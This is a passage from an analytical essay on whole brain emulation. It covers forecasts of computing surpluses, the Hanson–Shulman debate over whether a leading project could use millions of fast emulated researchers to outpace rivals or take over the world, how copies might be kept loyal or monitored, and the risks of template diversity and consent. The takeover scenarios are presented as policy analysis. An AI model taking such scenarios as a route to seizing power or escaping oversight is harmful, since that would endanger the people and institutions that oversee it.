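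Prices also do not always fall. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that during 2026 the cost of renting an NVIDIA H100 chip rose 35%, and that of the newer H200 rose 160%. A few years of shortage would make little difference to a 20-year trend. But if emulation arrived during a shortage, the first project would have to outbid AI companies for its hardware, and the surplus on the first day would be smaller than the trend implies.

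### How far to trust the model

Sandberg says the forecast should be taken "with a great deal of salt", since it mostly combines his own guesses. His guess about cell modelling is the shakiest. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, a commenter who is evidently Sandberg admitted he had "no good idea" how to estimate when the basic neuroscience would be done. The model requires an estimate anyway, and that estimate largely determines how often cell modelling comes last and by how many years.

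The small surplus when computing comes last also follows from how the model is defined. Computing counts as ready when the project's budget can just pay for one emulation. If nothing else delays the project, it spends its whole budget on one emulation, and the overshoot is $1 million divided by the budget. Budgets range from $1 million to $1 billion, so the overshoot must be between 0.001 and 1, whatever the model assumes about brains or computers. The argument that a surplus can't build up while everyone is short of computers is sound, but the 100,000 runs add no evidence for it.

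The large surpluses depend on the model's assumptions, especially that the technologies are nearly independent. Scanning and cell modelling share a starting date, but the model draws the level of detail, the price of computing and the research delays separately. It can therefore combine a very simple brain with a very late breakthrough in cell modelling. That combination is possible, because a mechanism can be hard to discover yet need little computing power to run. But researchers would probably work out a simple brain sooner than a complicated one, and cheaper computers would help them by allowing more experiments with models. Both links would make the most extreme surpluses rarer.

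Energy is another limit. Sandberg estimates how much energy emulations would use, and in some runs a single emulation needs more than the world's electricity production, but his price excludes electricity. Ordinary computing at room temperature uses at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules for each bit erased. Running 10<sup>16</sup> emulations at only 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second each, with one bit erased per operation, would take at least 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, several times the world's electricity supply. Nobody could do that for $1 million unless engineers had built computers that avoid erasing information.

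Some of the price curves are impossible for any computer design. The 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude, and its upper end is 3 × 10<sup>52</sup> instructions a second. Sandberg cites a limit of about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second for a kilogram of computer that stores its bits in single atoms, so a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of this computer to reach the upper end.

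A large surplus is still possible. A 20-year delay in cell modelling is well within the range that Sandberg considers. If arithmetic performance kept improving at recent rates and memory kept up, that delay would allow hundreds or thousands of copies per $1 million, enough to give the first project a large workforce immediately. Estimates in the billions deserve much less weight.

### Cheaper emulation through software

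The cushion makes the transition look safe if computing matures last, which is partly why Hanson prefers that order in *Bad Emulation Advance*. The worked example assumes that emulations get cheaper only because computers do, but Hanson expects software to cut the cost by a large factor too.

Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, thinks a project would begin with as much detail as it could afford, because the priority is to get an emulation that works at all. Once it had a sane, cooperative emulation, its main task would be to cut the cost of running it. Engineers would try many shortcuts and check after each that the emulation was still sane. Hanson expects "several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to be found easily at first", mostly through many small improvements, before further gains become hard.

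Three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000, which is how far the price has to fall in the example. If prices halve every two years, a tenfold saving from software would cut the cushion from 20 years to 13, a hundredfold saving would cut it to less than seven, and a thousandfold saving would remove it. In that last case, the project could run 1,000 copies on the same machines as its first $1 billion emulation as soon as the improved software was ready. Hanson thinks it might still take months or years to win regulatory approval and for people to accept emulations at work, but a government or company that used the copies internally could avoid most of these delays.

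Highly paid work shortens the cushion further. Hanson expects sales to begin when an emulation costs much less than the wages of some profession whose members are available to scan, which could happen while the price is still far above $1 million. If the machine lasted five years, someone who earns $2 million a year would be worth copying at nearly $10 million. The price would fall from $1 billion to that level in about 13 years, even if software didn't improve.

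The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that such savings were possible without much deeper understanding. In his reply to *Emulations Go Foom*, he compared achieving them to emulating a whole bird and then making the emulation several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how the bird works. He argued that anyone who could do that to a human emulation without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Hanson answered that he was measuring the savings relative to a first emulation that would probably contain far more detail than necessary.

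Hanson's answer is convincing about processing. Leaving out useless detail requires less understanding than redesigning a mind, because engineers can remove a feature and see whether behaviour changes. By the roadmap's figures, a project that began at the electrophysiology level and found that spiking neurons were enough would cut its processing needs by a factor of 10,000, or 1,000 after correcting the roadmap's arithmetic. But its memory needs would fall by only a fifth, from 10,000 terabytes to 8,000. If memory was a large part of the original requirements, the project would also need a more compact way to store synapses, and nobody knows how compact that storage could be.

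Commercial AI shows how fast costs can fall when software improves along with hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks fell about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes three to four years. Emulation costs would probably fall more slowly, because an AI company can replace its model with a different one that scores as well, while an emulation has to remain the same person. Still, the first emulation projects would have at least as strong a reason to cut costs as AI companies do, and emulated engineers could join the work.

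How much of the cushion remains depends on when engineers find the shortcuts. If computing comes last by a wide margin, they will have spent years emulating mice and cats on machines too small for a human, which gives them strong reason to discard unnecessary detail. Most of the savings would then make the first human emulation come sooner, and fewer would be left to suddenly reduce the computing power it needs afterwards. The danger is greater if a rich sponsor pays for a highly detailed human emulation before anyone has much practice with animals. Some shortcuts, such as those that affect speech or long-term planning, could also be impossible to test on a cat.

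Outsiders could use the animal work to estimate how much computing power could still be saved. If laboratories had learned to run an emulated mouse on a thousandth of the computing power the first one needed, and the first human emulation used the same shortcuts, another rapid thousandfold saving would be unlikely. If the human emulation didn't use them, its owners might need only months to achieve a similar saving.

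## Would spare computing power let the first project pull away from everyone else?

If the first successful project finds enough spare computers to run thousands of copies of an engineer, it could rent the copies out, or it could have them reduce the computing power emulation needs and then run more copies on the same machines. In November 2008, Hanson debated where the second choice would lead with Carl Shulman on Overcoming Bias. Shulman later wrote about emulation for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson expected competitors to catch up quickly, while Shulman thought the leader might end up in control of the world.

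### A boom with many owners

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expects dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a project with a 1% chance of working costs less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer. When one group produced a sane emulation, the news would attract enormous investment. Competitors would need time to retool if every group had taken a different approach, but Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he finds it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

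He also doubts that the same project would stay ahead. The first team with a working emulation might not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell one might not be the first to make emulation very cheap. The later stages depend on thousands of small improvements and on good relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators.

Hanson argues partly from history. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because a useful change in the human brain could not spread to chimpanzees. Farming and industry could spread by imitation, so early farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads. He expects emulation to resemble farming and industry. The leader might make trillions of dollars, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but neither could take over the world. Still, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted a break with the past more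 dramatic than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Shulman agreed that the change would be huge, but not that many competitors would share in it.

### Copying the engineers

Shulman's scenario starts when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper to run than a human engineer is to employ. Until then, the project has had perhaps a few thousand staff of uneven quality. Now it can emulate its best engineer, run the emulation fast while it studies an unfamiliar subject, and copy the trained version as often as its computers allow. Computers replace skilled people as the scarce resource. Shulman thinks that with a large share of a country's server farms, the project could immediately run many millions of copies at normal speed. If a few thousand people were still making progress just before this point, millions of excellent engineers should make much more, and every efficiency gain they find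 lets the same computers run more copies.

Shulman expects a government to supply the machines, because he doubts that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it with a private firm. A firm that somehow stayed independent could sell music, games and books made by fast emulations without revealing their origin. It could also secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for server time.

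Hanson called this argument "a basic economic confusion". A firm that can make a product for less than its selling price will earn profits, but anyone with money can invest in research. The firm's own emulations also cost it more than they seem to. Suppose a copy costs $50,000 a year to run and would earn $200,000 from an outside customer. A firm that keeps the copy for its own research gives up that $200,000, which is what a competitor would have to pay to hire it. Hanson added that if firms gained much by buying from themselves at cost, they would form large cooperatives to do so, but conglomerates usually become more efficient when they break up. The economist James Miller similarly argued that a competitor with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed, so higher earnings wouldn't give the leader a financial advantage.

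Shulman answered that he was describing a project that alone knows how to make cost-effective emulations. If it refuses to rent emulations to its competitors, the competitors have to hire humans, and their borrowed money buys far less research. Renting emulations out widely would also risk leaking the secret and would end the monopoly.

Another weakness of Hanson's reply is that only the first few copies would earn the $200,000. A firm that offered a million more engineers for hire would drive down engineers' pay, so it would give up much less by keeping the last of them for itself. The more spare computing power a project has, the less it loses by using most of its copies for its own research.

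Much then depends on how long the secret lasts. Shulman pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for months and armies for much longer. He said the Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of the project's scientists supported communism, but had more success keeping them from the Nazis. Hanson replied that he had never said nobody keeps secrets, only that human projects leak far more to one another than humans did to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but we can't infer from it whether a leak would take a month or a decade. How much a month matters depends on how much research the leader can do in that time.

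### A model of runaway research

Shulman wrote down a small model of this. Let s be the researcher-years of work already done on improving emulation, h the project's hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run after that much work. The project has h × e(s) researchers, and each adds one researcher-year per year:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run. He says that steady doubling requires a different function e for each value of h, that much less hardware would slow progress to a crawl, and that ten times more would make it explode. The equation doesn't quite support this. If e stays the same function of s, h only multiplies the rate. Measure time as T = h × t and the equation becomes

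ds/dT = e(s)

in which h no longer appears. A project with ten times the hardware goes through exactly the same stages in a tenth of the time. Progress that fizzles out on a small machine also fizzles out on a large one, only sooner. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends entirely on e.

If e is proportional to s, doubling the accumulated research s also doubles the number of researchers the machines can run, so s grows exponentially. A project that has done 10,000 researcher-years of work and can run 1,000 emulated researchers would double s every ln 2 × 10,000 / 1,000 = 6.9 years. With a thousand times the hardware, it would start with a million researchers and double s every 2.5 days. The table gives the times for this rule and three others.

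| How e grows with accumulated research | First three doublings of s, starting with 1,000 researchers | First three doublings of s, starting with 1,000,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10, 20 and 40 years | 3.7, 7.3 and 15 days |
| As the square root of s | 8.3, 12 and 17 years | 3.0, 4.3 and 6.1 days |
| In proportion to s | 6.9 years each | 2.5 days each |
| As the square of s | 5, 2.5 and 1.3 years | 1.8, 0.9 and 0.5 days |

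Only the last rule gives an explosion in the strict sense. Mathematically, s becomes infinite after ten years with the smaller workforce and after 3.7 days with the larger one. In practice, efficiency would have to reach some limit first.

But a leader doesn't need an explosion to get far ahead. Suppose its nearest competitor is one year behind, as Hanson expects, and efficiency grows only as the square root of accumulated research. By the end of the year, a leader that starts with 1,000 researchers can run about 5% more emulations per machine, while one that starts with a million can run 51 times as many. The two cases differ only in spare computing power. A surplus that large is plausible if cell modelling comes 20 years after cheap computing. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes a similar jump for AI in general, with the supply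 of outstanding AI researchers quickly rising from 10,000 to 10 million or more.

Nobody has measured e for emulation, but the history of computers offers a rough comparison. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, discusses Bostrom's claim that roughly constant design effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort kept increasing. If effort had been constant, capacity would have grown exponentially with accumulated research, a far more explosive rule than any in the table. His objection removes the support for that rule, but it doesn't show that growth would fizzle out. If effort and capacity both grew exponentially, the rule depends on their relative growth rates. Computers followed the square rule if capacity grew twice as fast as effort, and the square root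 rule if it grew half as fast.

Hanson's forecast of large, easy savings that soon run out implies another shape, in which e rises steeply and then flattens. A leader with plenty of computers might reach the flat part within weeks, then stay there while competitors caught up. The outcome would depend on what the leader did with its temporary technical advantage.

### Late software and spare hardware

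Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) begins with several AI researchers' argument that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. They argued that cheap computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two decades of that. In a blog post explaining the paper's response, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg accepts that computers will become cheap enough but doubts that software will follow so promptly. He points out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI.

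He suspects that progress was limited by the need for rare insights and for experiments that had to be done one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand people could do in ten years.

There is hardware to spare only if software is the last obstacle to human-level AI. In that case, the makers of the first human-level AI can immediately run many copies, or fast ones. If hardware is the last obstacle, the intelligence explosion at first goes no faster than computers improve. Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gentle transition, while a pessimist should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. Salamon (2011), a colleague of Shulman's at the Singularity Institute, also notes that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough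 hardware to run the first AIs at far more than human speed.

Sandberg's evidence about AI predates the large gains that AI companies made by training on more hardware. But his conclusion about surpluses of computing power is conditional and doesn't depend on that evidence. He also applies it to emulation, warning that a field held up by neuroscience would build up the same surplus.

His explanation for the delay also weakens Shulman's model. If cell modelling came last because more researchers couldn't speed it up, a million emulated researchers might not speed up the next stage much either. The equation assumes that a million researchers get a thousand times as much done as a thousand. If a team's output instead rose as the 0.7 power of its size, a team a thousand times larger would get only 126 times as much done. When e is proportional to s, the first doubling with a million researchers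 would then take about three weeks instead of two and a half days.

Finding out how neurons work may require one decisive insight, but a large workforce could divide up the next stage, the search for shortcuts that Hanson describes. His account of cost-cutting therefore fits Shulman's scenario rather well. Running a small team faster would also avoid having to coordinate a million people.

Running emulations faster doesn't speed up work that has to wait for the outside world. Experiments on living tissue take as long as they always did, and so does building a chip factory. Tests of new software can run as fast as the emulations do, but they take computing power away from the researchers. If tests used half the hardware, the 2.5-day doubling would take five days. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the technology ethics institute IEET, reproduces Sandberg's list of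 factors that might most limit how fast intelligence can improve itself. The list includes gathering empirical information, the availability of investment, bandwidth and the complexity of software, all of which Shulman's equation leaves out. The article argues that these limits don't make an explosion unlikely. Davidson and Houlden's later model of AI research, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, has separate parameters for the returns to research, the diminishing value of parallel labour and the distance to the limits of software.

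These corrections slow the leader down, but it could still outpace its competitors. If the million-researcher project made only a hundredth of the progress the equation implies, it would still do 10,000 researcher-years of work in its first year, as much as everyone on the project had done before that year.

### Would the copies stay loyal?

A leader trying to take over the world would need copies willing to help. In one of Shulman's scenarios from 2008, a government scans only a few people, chosen for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It tests their copies thoroughly, even to destruction, and regularly replaces working copies with fresh ones from the original file. Some copies operate weapons and watch the human population while others do research.

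Hanson replied that profit-seeking projects would choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their devotion. Twins fight and ideological movements split, so he doubted that copies of such people would cooperate well enough to hold a strong cartel together. He added that changing human nature to make them more obedient would take time. He admitted that one could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running a project, and that the result was "not a pretty sight". Shulman thought Hanson's conclusion depended mostly on his assumption about profit. He argued that even the head of a private firm would earn more from copies that cooperated, and might prefer to copy trusted friends or relatives.

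Shulman developed the idea further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its aims. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply productivity severalfold, because no copy would be tired or bored. It would also prevent loyalties from drifting, because no copy would live long enough to change its mind. The members would have to accept deletion, but some people might, because someone who regards a near-identical copy as a continuation of themselves could see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

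Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He observed that evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. People within a firm, for instance, share values more than people within a nation do. Copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned into one mind, so a group that keeps going back to a single version will innovate less. He thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the coordination that Shulman wanted from loyalty, with fewer drawbacks.

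The objection about innovation is a good one, but it applies to some jobs more than others. A guard can do useful work for a day and then be replaced by yesterday's copy, but a researcher can't do useful work if they forget everything each evening. A leading project could therefore use this method to keep its police and soldiers loyal more easily than the scientists it needs to stay ahead. The scientists could write down their results for the next copy to read, but each copy would have to spend time relearning them, and some scientists might have to live long enough to develop opinions of their own.

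Shulman also argued that Hanson's competitive economy requires remarkable obedience. Most emulations in it would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, and would expect to lose it when more productive copies outbid them. If whole groups of copies would accept deletion, he said, a ruler could get equally obedient copies to help conquer the world. If they wouldn't, they might seize the property of the humans who owned the hardware. Hanson replied that farmers had long faced starvation if their land failed to feed them, and that emulations could agree to their terms before anyone created them. Farmers show that people can respect property under severe pressure, but they didn't usually know when they would starve. Emulations might know when they would be deleted, and could spend their last weeks organising with millions of others in the same position.

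### Would the leader attack?

Hanson saw no special reason for war. He argued that nuclear weapons are useful only for fighting, whereas emulation is a way to produce things more cheaply, and countries would adopt it for profit. He said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and that people who assume everyone else is preparing for total war will prepare for it themselves and may bring it about.

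Shulman claimed that states with less to gain from peace tend to be less peaceful, and that a state able to disarm its rivals safely will usually do so, though he denied thinking peace impossible. A ruler normally has selfish reasons to spare other people, because it can trade with them or tax them. Those reasons disappear once human work is worth less than it costs to feed a human. Shulman wanted treaties backed by inspection or, failing that, a leader whom others had reason to trust. Miller agreed with him about incentives, saying that war is rare today mostly because it is unprofitable.

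If computing is the last technology to mature and the first emulation uses most of a billion-dollar machine, its owner has one expensive worker and can't disarm anyone. Hanson's description of emulation as just another way to cut costs would then fit fairly well for some years. If the owner can instead run a million copies in the first week, it may briefly be able to disarm a rival that will have the same ability a year later. Both sides would know that this advantage would soon end, which gives the leader a reason to act quickly and the rival a reason to strike first.

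There are also dangers if computing power matures last. Miller imagined a first emulation that is very expensive and takes ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Everyone could then predict that cheaper ones would follow, and he expected governments to spend trillions of dollars trying to develop them first. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly, but each would be better off taking risks whatever the other did. Governments could therefore spend the years of warning on an arms race instead of preparing.

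### Four years or four thousand

A careful leader might put spare computing power to better use. Salamon makes this case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Salamon thinks a world with emulations would keep changing, because emulated researchers could design more powerful AI faster than humans could. She is interested in whether they would also be better placed to make it safe.

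Salamon's example is the atomic bomb, for which she puts the United States about four years ahead of the next country. Suppose the first emulation project has the same lead and enough computing power for a speed-up of 1,000. Its researchers could then do 4,000 years of thinking before anyone caught up, or 400 years at a speed-up of 100. A project with no spare hardware would get four years at most and might lose the race if it stopped to be careful. The surplus would let the leader spend centuries of thinking time on caution. She thinks emulations suit this work because they start out with human values and are much more familiar than a new kind of AI. Their owner could also test one repeatedly from the same starting point and give it a carefully limited role. She compares this to a prison designed for constant observation, calls the picture "sort of a dystopic vision", and accepts that moral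 objections might prevent it.

The same work that has to wait for the outside world limits her argument too. If making AI safe takes A years of thinking and B years of waiting for events that no speed-up can hurry, a project with speed-up v needs

B + A/v

calendar years. With 400 years of thinking, one year of waiting and a speed-up of 1,000, the project finishes in about 17 months. With five years of waiting, a four-year lead is too short at any speed. Even ordinary computers would seem slow to the emulations. A program that runs for a day would keep a researcher at that speed waiting for nearly three subjective years. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because researchers could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. But it also limits how many experiments they could do in succession.

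Nobody knows whether a person could stay sane and keep the same aims for a thousand years. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined many copies slowly going insane in the same way. A project could start again from saved copies every few subjective decades and pass its results to them in writing, as human scholars do. It would still need to check that each new generation was working towards the same goal, but few of the humans in charge could read more than a tiny fraction of what the emulations wrote.

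The leader also has to know that it is ahead. At a speed-up of 1,000, a one-month lead would give it 83 subjective years, which might be enough for a lot of safety work. But a leader that wrongly believed its rival was only a day behind would probably spend that time trying to win. The historical example isn't encouraging, since the United States used part of its four-year nuclear monopoly to build more bombs.

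When a rival arrives, it can use the spare computing power too. A reckless project with the same speed-up could do a decade of research in under four days. The careful leader must therefore have finished its work by the time a rival arrives, or have some way to stop it. Stopping every rival would require something close to the worldwide control that Shulman described in 2008. Salamon's argument works best for a leader that has a long lead and good intentions, and would give up that control afterwards. If the leader wanted to keep control, the same thousand years of thinking would make it much harder for others to resist.

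Shulman's work on superorganisms suggests how rivals might check one another without a single ruler. Each side would contribute copies of its emulations to joint inspection teams, which could examine every laboratory for treaty violations. The teams would be allowed to send only short, public messages, and resetting them to a saved state would erase any secrets they had seen. This would use spare computing power for defence, and neither side would have to trust the other's intentions. Governments would still have to negotiate the treaty at human speed, so they would need to agree on most of it before the first emulation worked.

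## Does it matter how many people are scanned first, and whether computers can be secured?

A thousand copies of one loyal engineer would need the same computers as a thousand different people, but they would probably behave very differently in a struggle for power. The owner of the computers may also lose control of them. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) connects both problems to the order of research. Peter Eckersley worked mostly on encryption at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Anders Sandberg wrote the Monte Carlo model.

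"Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" examines whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether any policy could make it safer. It concludes that the danger probably depends on the order in which the research happens, but it presents some of its answers with more confidence than others.

| Question | Answer | Reason or condition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should emulation come early or late? | Early appears safer | Slower processors would make its effects more gradual | True "broadly speaking" |
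| Should scanning come before a full understanding of the brain? | It may be safer | The initial population of emulations would be larger | Weaker, and more dependent on the scenario |
| Does computer security matter? | Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, and more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take it | The balance between attackers and defenders | The connection seems strong |
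| Should the research be open? | Open research appears safer if computers can be secured, but may be more dangerous if they can't | Some arguments suggest that they can | Tentatively yes |

Eckersley repeated the argument for an early arrival a year later, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). He says that research aimed at emulation would bring the date forward and so reduce the speed at which emulations could run. He also mentions that chips might stop improving before neuroscience is ready, in which case further delay would not add to the surplus of computing power and there would be less reason to hurry. But he doubts that progress would stop altogether when the current trend in chips ends, because the brain is small and uses little power.

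Developing the first emulation earlier reduces the computing surplus only by as much as computers would have improved in the meantime. If computing prices halve every two years, moving the first emulation from 2070 to 2060 makes the surplus 32 times smaller. A project that could have run 1,000 copies per $1 million in 2070 could still run about 31 in 2060. Governments would also have ten fewer years to prepare, so a slightly more gradual transition may not be worth the lost time.

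### How stored scans could widen the first population

If laboratories can scan whole human brains before they can model the cells, they can collect scans for years. Once somebody works out the cell models, every usable scan can be run as a person. Sandberg points out that if scanning comes last, many emulations may be copies of a few scanned brains.

Eckersley and Sandberg's "initial population" could mean the number of copies or the number of different people. Computing power limits the number of copies, so collecting scans wouldn't increase it. Their claim makes most sense if it is about the number of different people.

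*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that scanning a human brain is feasible but will always be a large physical undertaking. With the equipment imagined in the 2008 roadmap, scanning one brain would take about seven and a half years, so a single plant would need about 37,500 years to scan 5,000. Collecting many scans would require far cheaper and faster machines.

Storage is also a problem, especially when cell modelling lags. The roadmap's image of a brain has 10<sup>21</sup> points. If only a tenth of the tissue needs full resolution and each point takes one byte, the images fill about 100 million terabytes, which would cost $1 billion to store at $10 a terabyte. A finished brain model needs only about 10,000 terabytes, which would cost $100,000. But until researchers understand the cells, they don't know which details they can throw away. Storing raw images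 of 5,000 people would cost $5 trillion, compared with $500 million for finished models. Compression and cheaper storage would narrow this gap, but early collectors would probably keep only a few complete scans.

They could keep preserved brains instead of scans. A preserved brain needs no disk space, and technicians could later stain it for whatever molecule turned out to matter. These brains could supply templates even if scanning came last. But each one would still have to be scanned after the cell models were ready, so the number of different people emulated would grow over years instead of jumping on the first day. Emulating the widest range of people from the start would require thousands of finished scans that happen to contain the right information, which seems unlikely unless medicine or basic research has made whole-brain scans routine.

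### A million copies from 5 people or from 5,000

Suppose the first project can run a million copies at human speed. It could make 200,000 copies of each of 5 people, or 200 copies of each of 5,000. Suppose also that one person in ten has some trait that matters, such as a willingness to join a coup, and that the project chooses whom to scan without regard to that trait.

| | 5 templates | 5,000 templates |
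|---|---|---|
| Copies of each person | 200,000 | 200 |
| Workforce lost if one person's copies stop work | 20% | 0.02% |
| People whose copies make up a majority | 3 | 2,501 |
| Pairs of people who could make a deal | 10 | About 12.5 million |
| Chance that most copies have the one-in-ten trait | 0.86% | Practically zero |

With five templates, each person's copies have a strong bargaining position. If all 200,000 copies of the best chip designer refuse to work, the owner may have nobody comparable to replace them. Five people can also negotiate with one another easily, and any three of them speak for most of the workforce. An owner with 5,000 templates can replace 200 strikers by copying someone more willing, which is quick if there is spare hardware. Scanning more people therefore reduces the risk of a conspiracy among emulations, but leaves each emulation more vulnerable to its employer.

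Shared loyalty has a similar double effect. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Eckersley expects an emulation and its copies to pursue a common goal, which makes them easier to manage. At present, a billionaire who manages badly will probably build a bad organisation, while someone with little money who manages well can sometimes gain real power. An emulation with a thousand times the resources could gain a thousand times the capacity by copying itself. Hanson's doubts about whether copies would stay united apply here too, but five large groups could quarrel internally and still be better coordinated than 5,000 strangers.

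The difference is clearest for hidden weaknesses. Suppose that one person in a hundred goes insane after ten subjective years as an emulation. On average, 10,000 of the million copies would go insane, whether they were made from five templates or 5,000. With five templates, there is a 95% chance that no copies do, and a 5% chance that at least 200,000 break down at about the same time. With 5,000 templates, the copies of about 50 people would almost certainly break down, but the rest of the workforce could cope with the loss. Similarly, an attacker who learned how to deceive one copy could try the same trick on 199,999 others if there were five templates, but on only 199 if there were 5,000.

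These calculations treat the templates as independent, which they might not be. A government could find 5,000 fanatics in a large country almost as easily as five. If it chooses every template for loyalty, the table's last row no longer applies, because nearly all the templates have the trait. A common upbringing or a bug in the software that runs them could also make thousands of different people fail together.

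The number of scans can mislead in another way, because the owner may not use them equally. A common measure of diversity is

effective number = 1 / (p<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + p<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + ...)

where each p is one template's share of the copies. If 5,000 templates have equal shares, the effective number is 5,000. If the five most productive people supply 90% of the copies and the other 4,995 share the remainder, it is about six. Hanson expects employers to copy the best workers heavily, so most of a large collection might sit unused. Spare computing power makes this easier because a single favourite can fill all the machines.

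An even start might not last either. Eckersley worries that emulations that try to reproduce as much as possible might come to dominate and eventually own everything, even without violence. A person with 200 of a million copies needs only about 12 more doublings than everyone else to equal the original population. He also worries about people with dangerous personalities, including sociopaths, gaining power through emulation. A project with 5,000 templates would almost certainly include some of them. Their presence is tolerable if they hold a fraction of a percent of the computing power and can't get more.

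### Choosing the templates

Choosing carefully whom to scan first might give better protection than scanning many people. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) want the first person scanned to be averse to conflict, to have long been satisfied with life, and to care more about other people's welfare than about power. They suggest candidates aged 21 to 65 and a long training period, like that of astronauts, during which the researchers get to know them. They compare the decision to choosing a god, because they believe that an emulation will inevitably become superintelligent.

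Their criteria are sensible, but they measure how people behave under human conditions. Nobody has observed how a contented, peaceable person behaves after a century of subjective time or with power over a million copies. If the project copies only one carefully chosen person, any mistake in the selection affects the whole population. An aversion to conflict could become a shared weakness if the copies had to resist an owner's criminal orders. Screening 5,000 people less thoroughly might be safer than screening one person very well.

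Feygin and colleagues would also bar everyone involved in the research, and their families, because they might feel pressured to volunteer. The Human Genome Project made a similar rule for laboratory staff. The proposed ban would prohibit Shulman's scenario, in which a project copies its own best engineer. A project in a race would have a strong reason to break the ban, since its engineers already know the work and are readily available.

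### Warning or diversity?

If cell modelling matures last, the first emulations are most likely to come from a wide range of people, but the public gets the least warning and there may be a large surplus of computers. Hanson considers this order the worst, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg see a possible advantage in it. They all agree about computing, however. If it matures last by a wide margin, laboratories have time to collect scans while the public watches larger and larger animal emulations. Warning and diversity conflict only if computers are ready before either scanning or cell modelling.

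In that case, warning should usually count for more. A narrow population can become wider. If the number of people scanned doubles each year, a world that begins with 5 templates reaches 5,000 in about ten years. Nobody can recover the warning time once the first emulation is running. Governments with 20 years of warning could also require the first project to use many templates, but many templates wouldn't give a surprised government more time.

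The one strong argument on the other side is that ten years is a long time compared with the lead of about a year that Hanson expects. If five people's copies, or the owner of those copies, could take power in the first year, they would already control the world by the time more people were scanned. Scanning many people at the start would then prevent a disaster that adding them slowly could not, but only if the templates were free to act differently and had different masters.

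Ownership therefore matters more than the size of the collection. If one government holds all 5,000 scans and also makes the discovery in cell modelling, it can run only the scans it trusts. If 50 hospitals and universities in different countries hold 100 scans each, then once the discovery spreads, all 50 could run emulations at nearly the same time. They would still need computers, and the richest would run the most copies, but no single owner could choose the whole population. According to Gizmodo's account of his views on emulation ethics, Sandberg expects disputes about who owns brain scans. The law on medical samples might therefore determine who holds power after a breakthrough in neuroscience.

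The need for consent makes a large archive harder to use than its size suggests. A patient who donated a brain for dementia research in 2040 didn't agree to work as an emulation in 2065. Feygin and colleagues point out that donors to the Human Genome Project couldn't later withdraw their data from the public database. A person whose brain is emulated might also regret the decision and be unable to undo it, because ethical rules might forbid anyone to switch off the emulation. The researchers want volunteers to consider this before the scan, while they can still withdraw.

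People who pay to have their brains preserved may not have consented to every use of an emulation. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of specialists in brain preservation, asked whether emulation could be genuine revival. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about emulation would by definition stay enthusiastic. But the survey also notes that some supporters regard each copy as a distinct person from the moment it is made, and its termination as a death. Somebody with that view could agree to one revival but be horrified if an employer made 200 copies and deleted each one after its job.

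People may also agree to be scanned too readily. Brown, quoted by the McGovern Institute, a brain-research centre at MIT, warns that people could give up their health or agency to build a digital model that isn't really them. Scientists don't agree on how good a model would have to be.

Making copies work without their consent would be wrong in itself and would also make the transition riskier. The copies would have a reason to sabotage their owners or to help a rival who promised them freedom. An owner who feared this would run only the most obedient templates, and so give up the diversity that made a large archive attractive.

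### If computing power can be stolen

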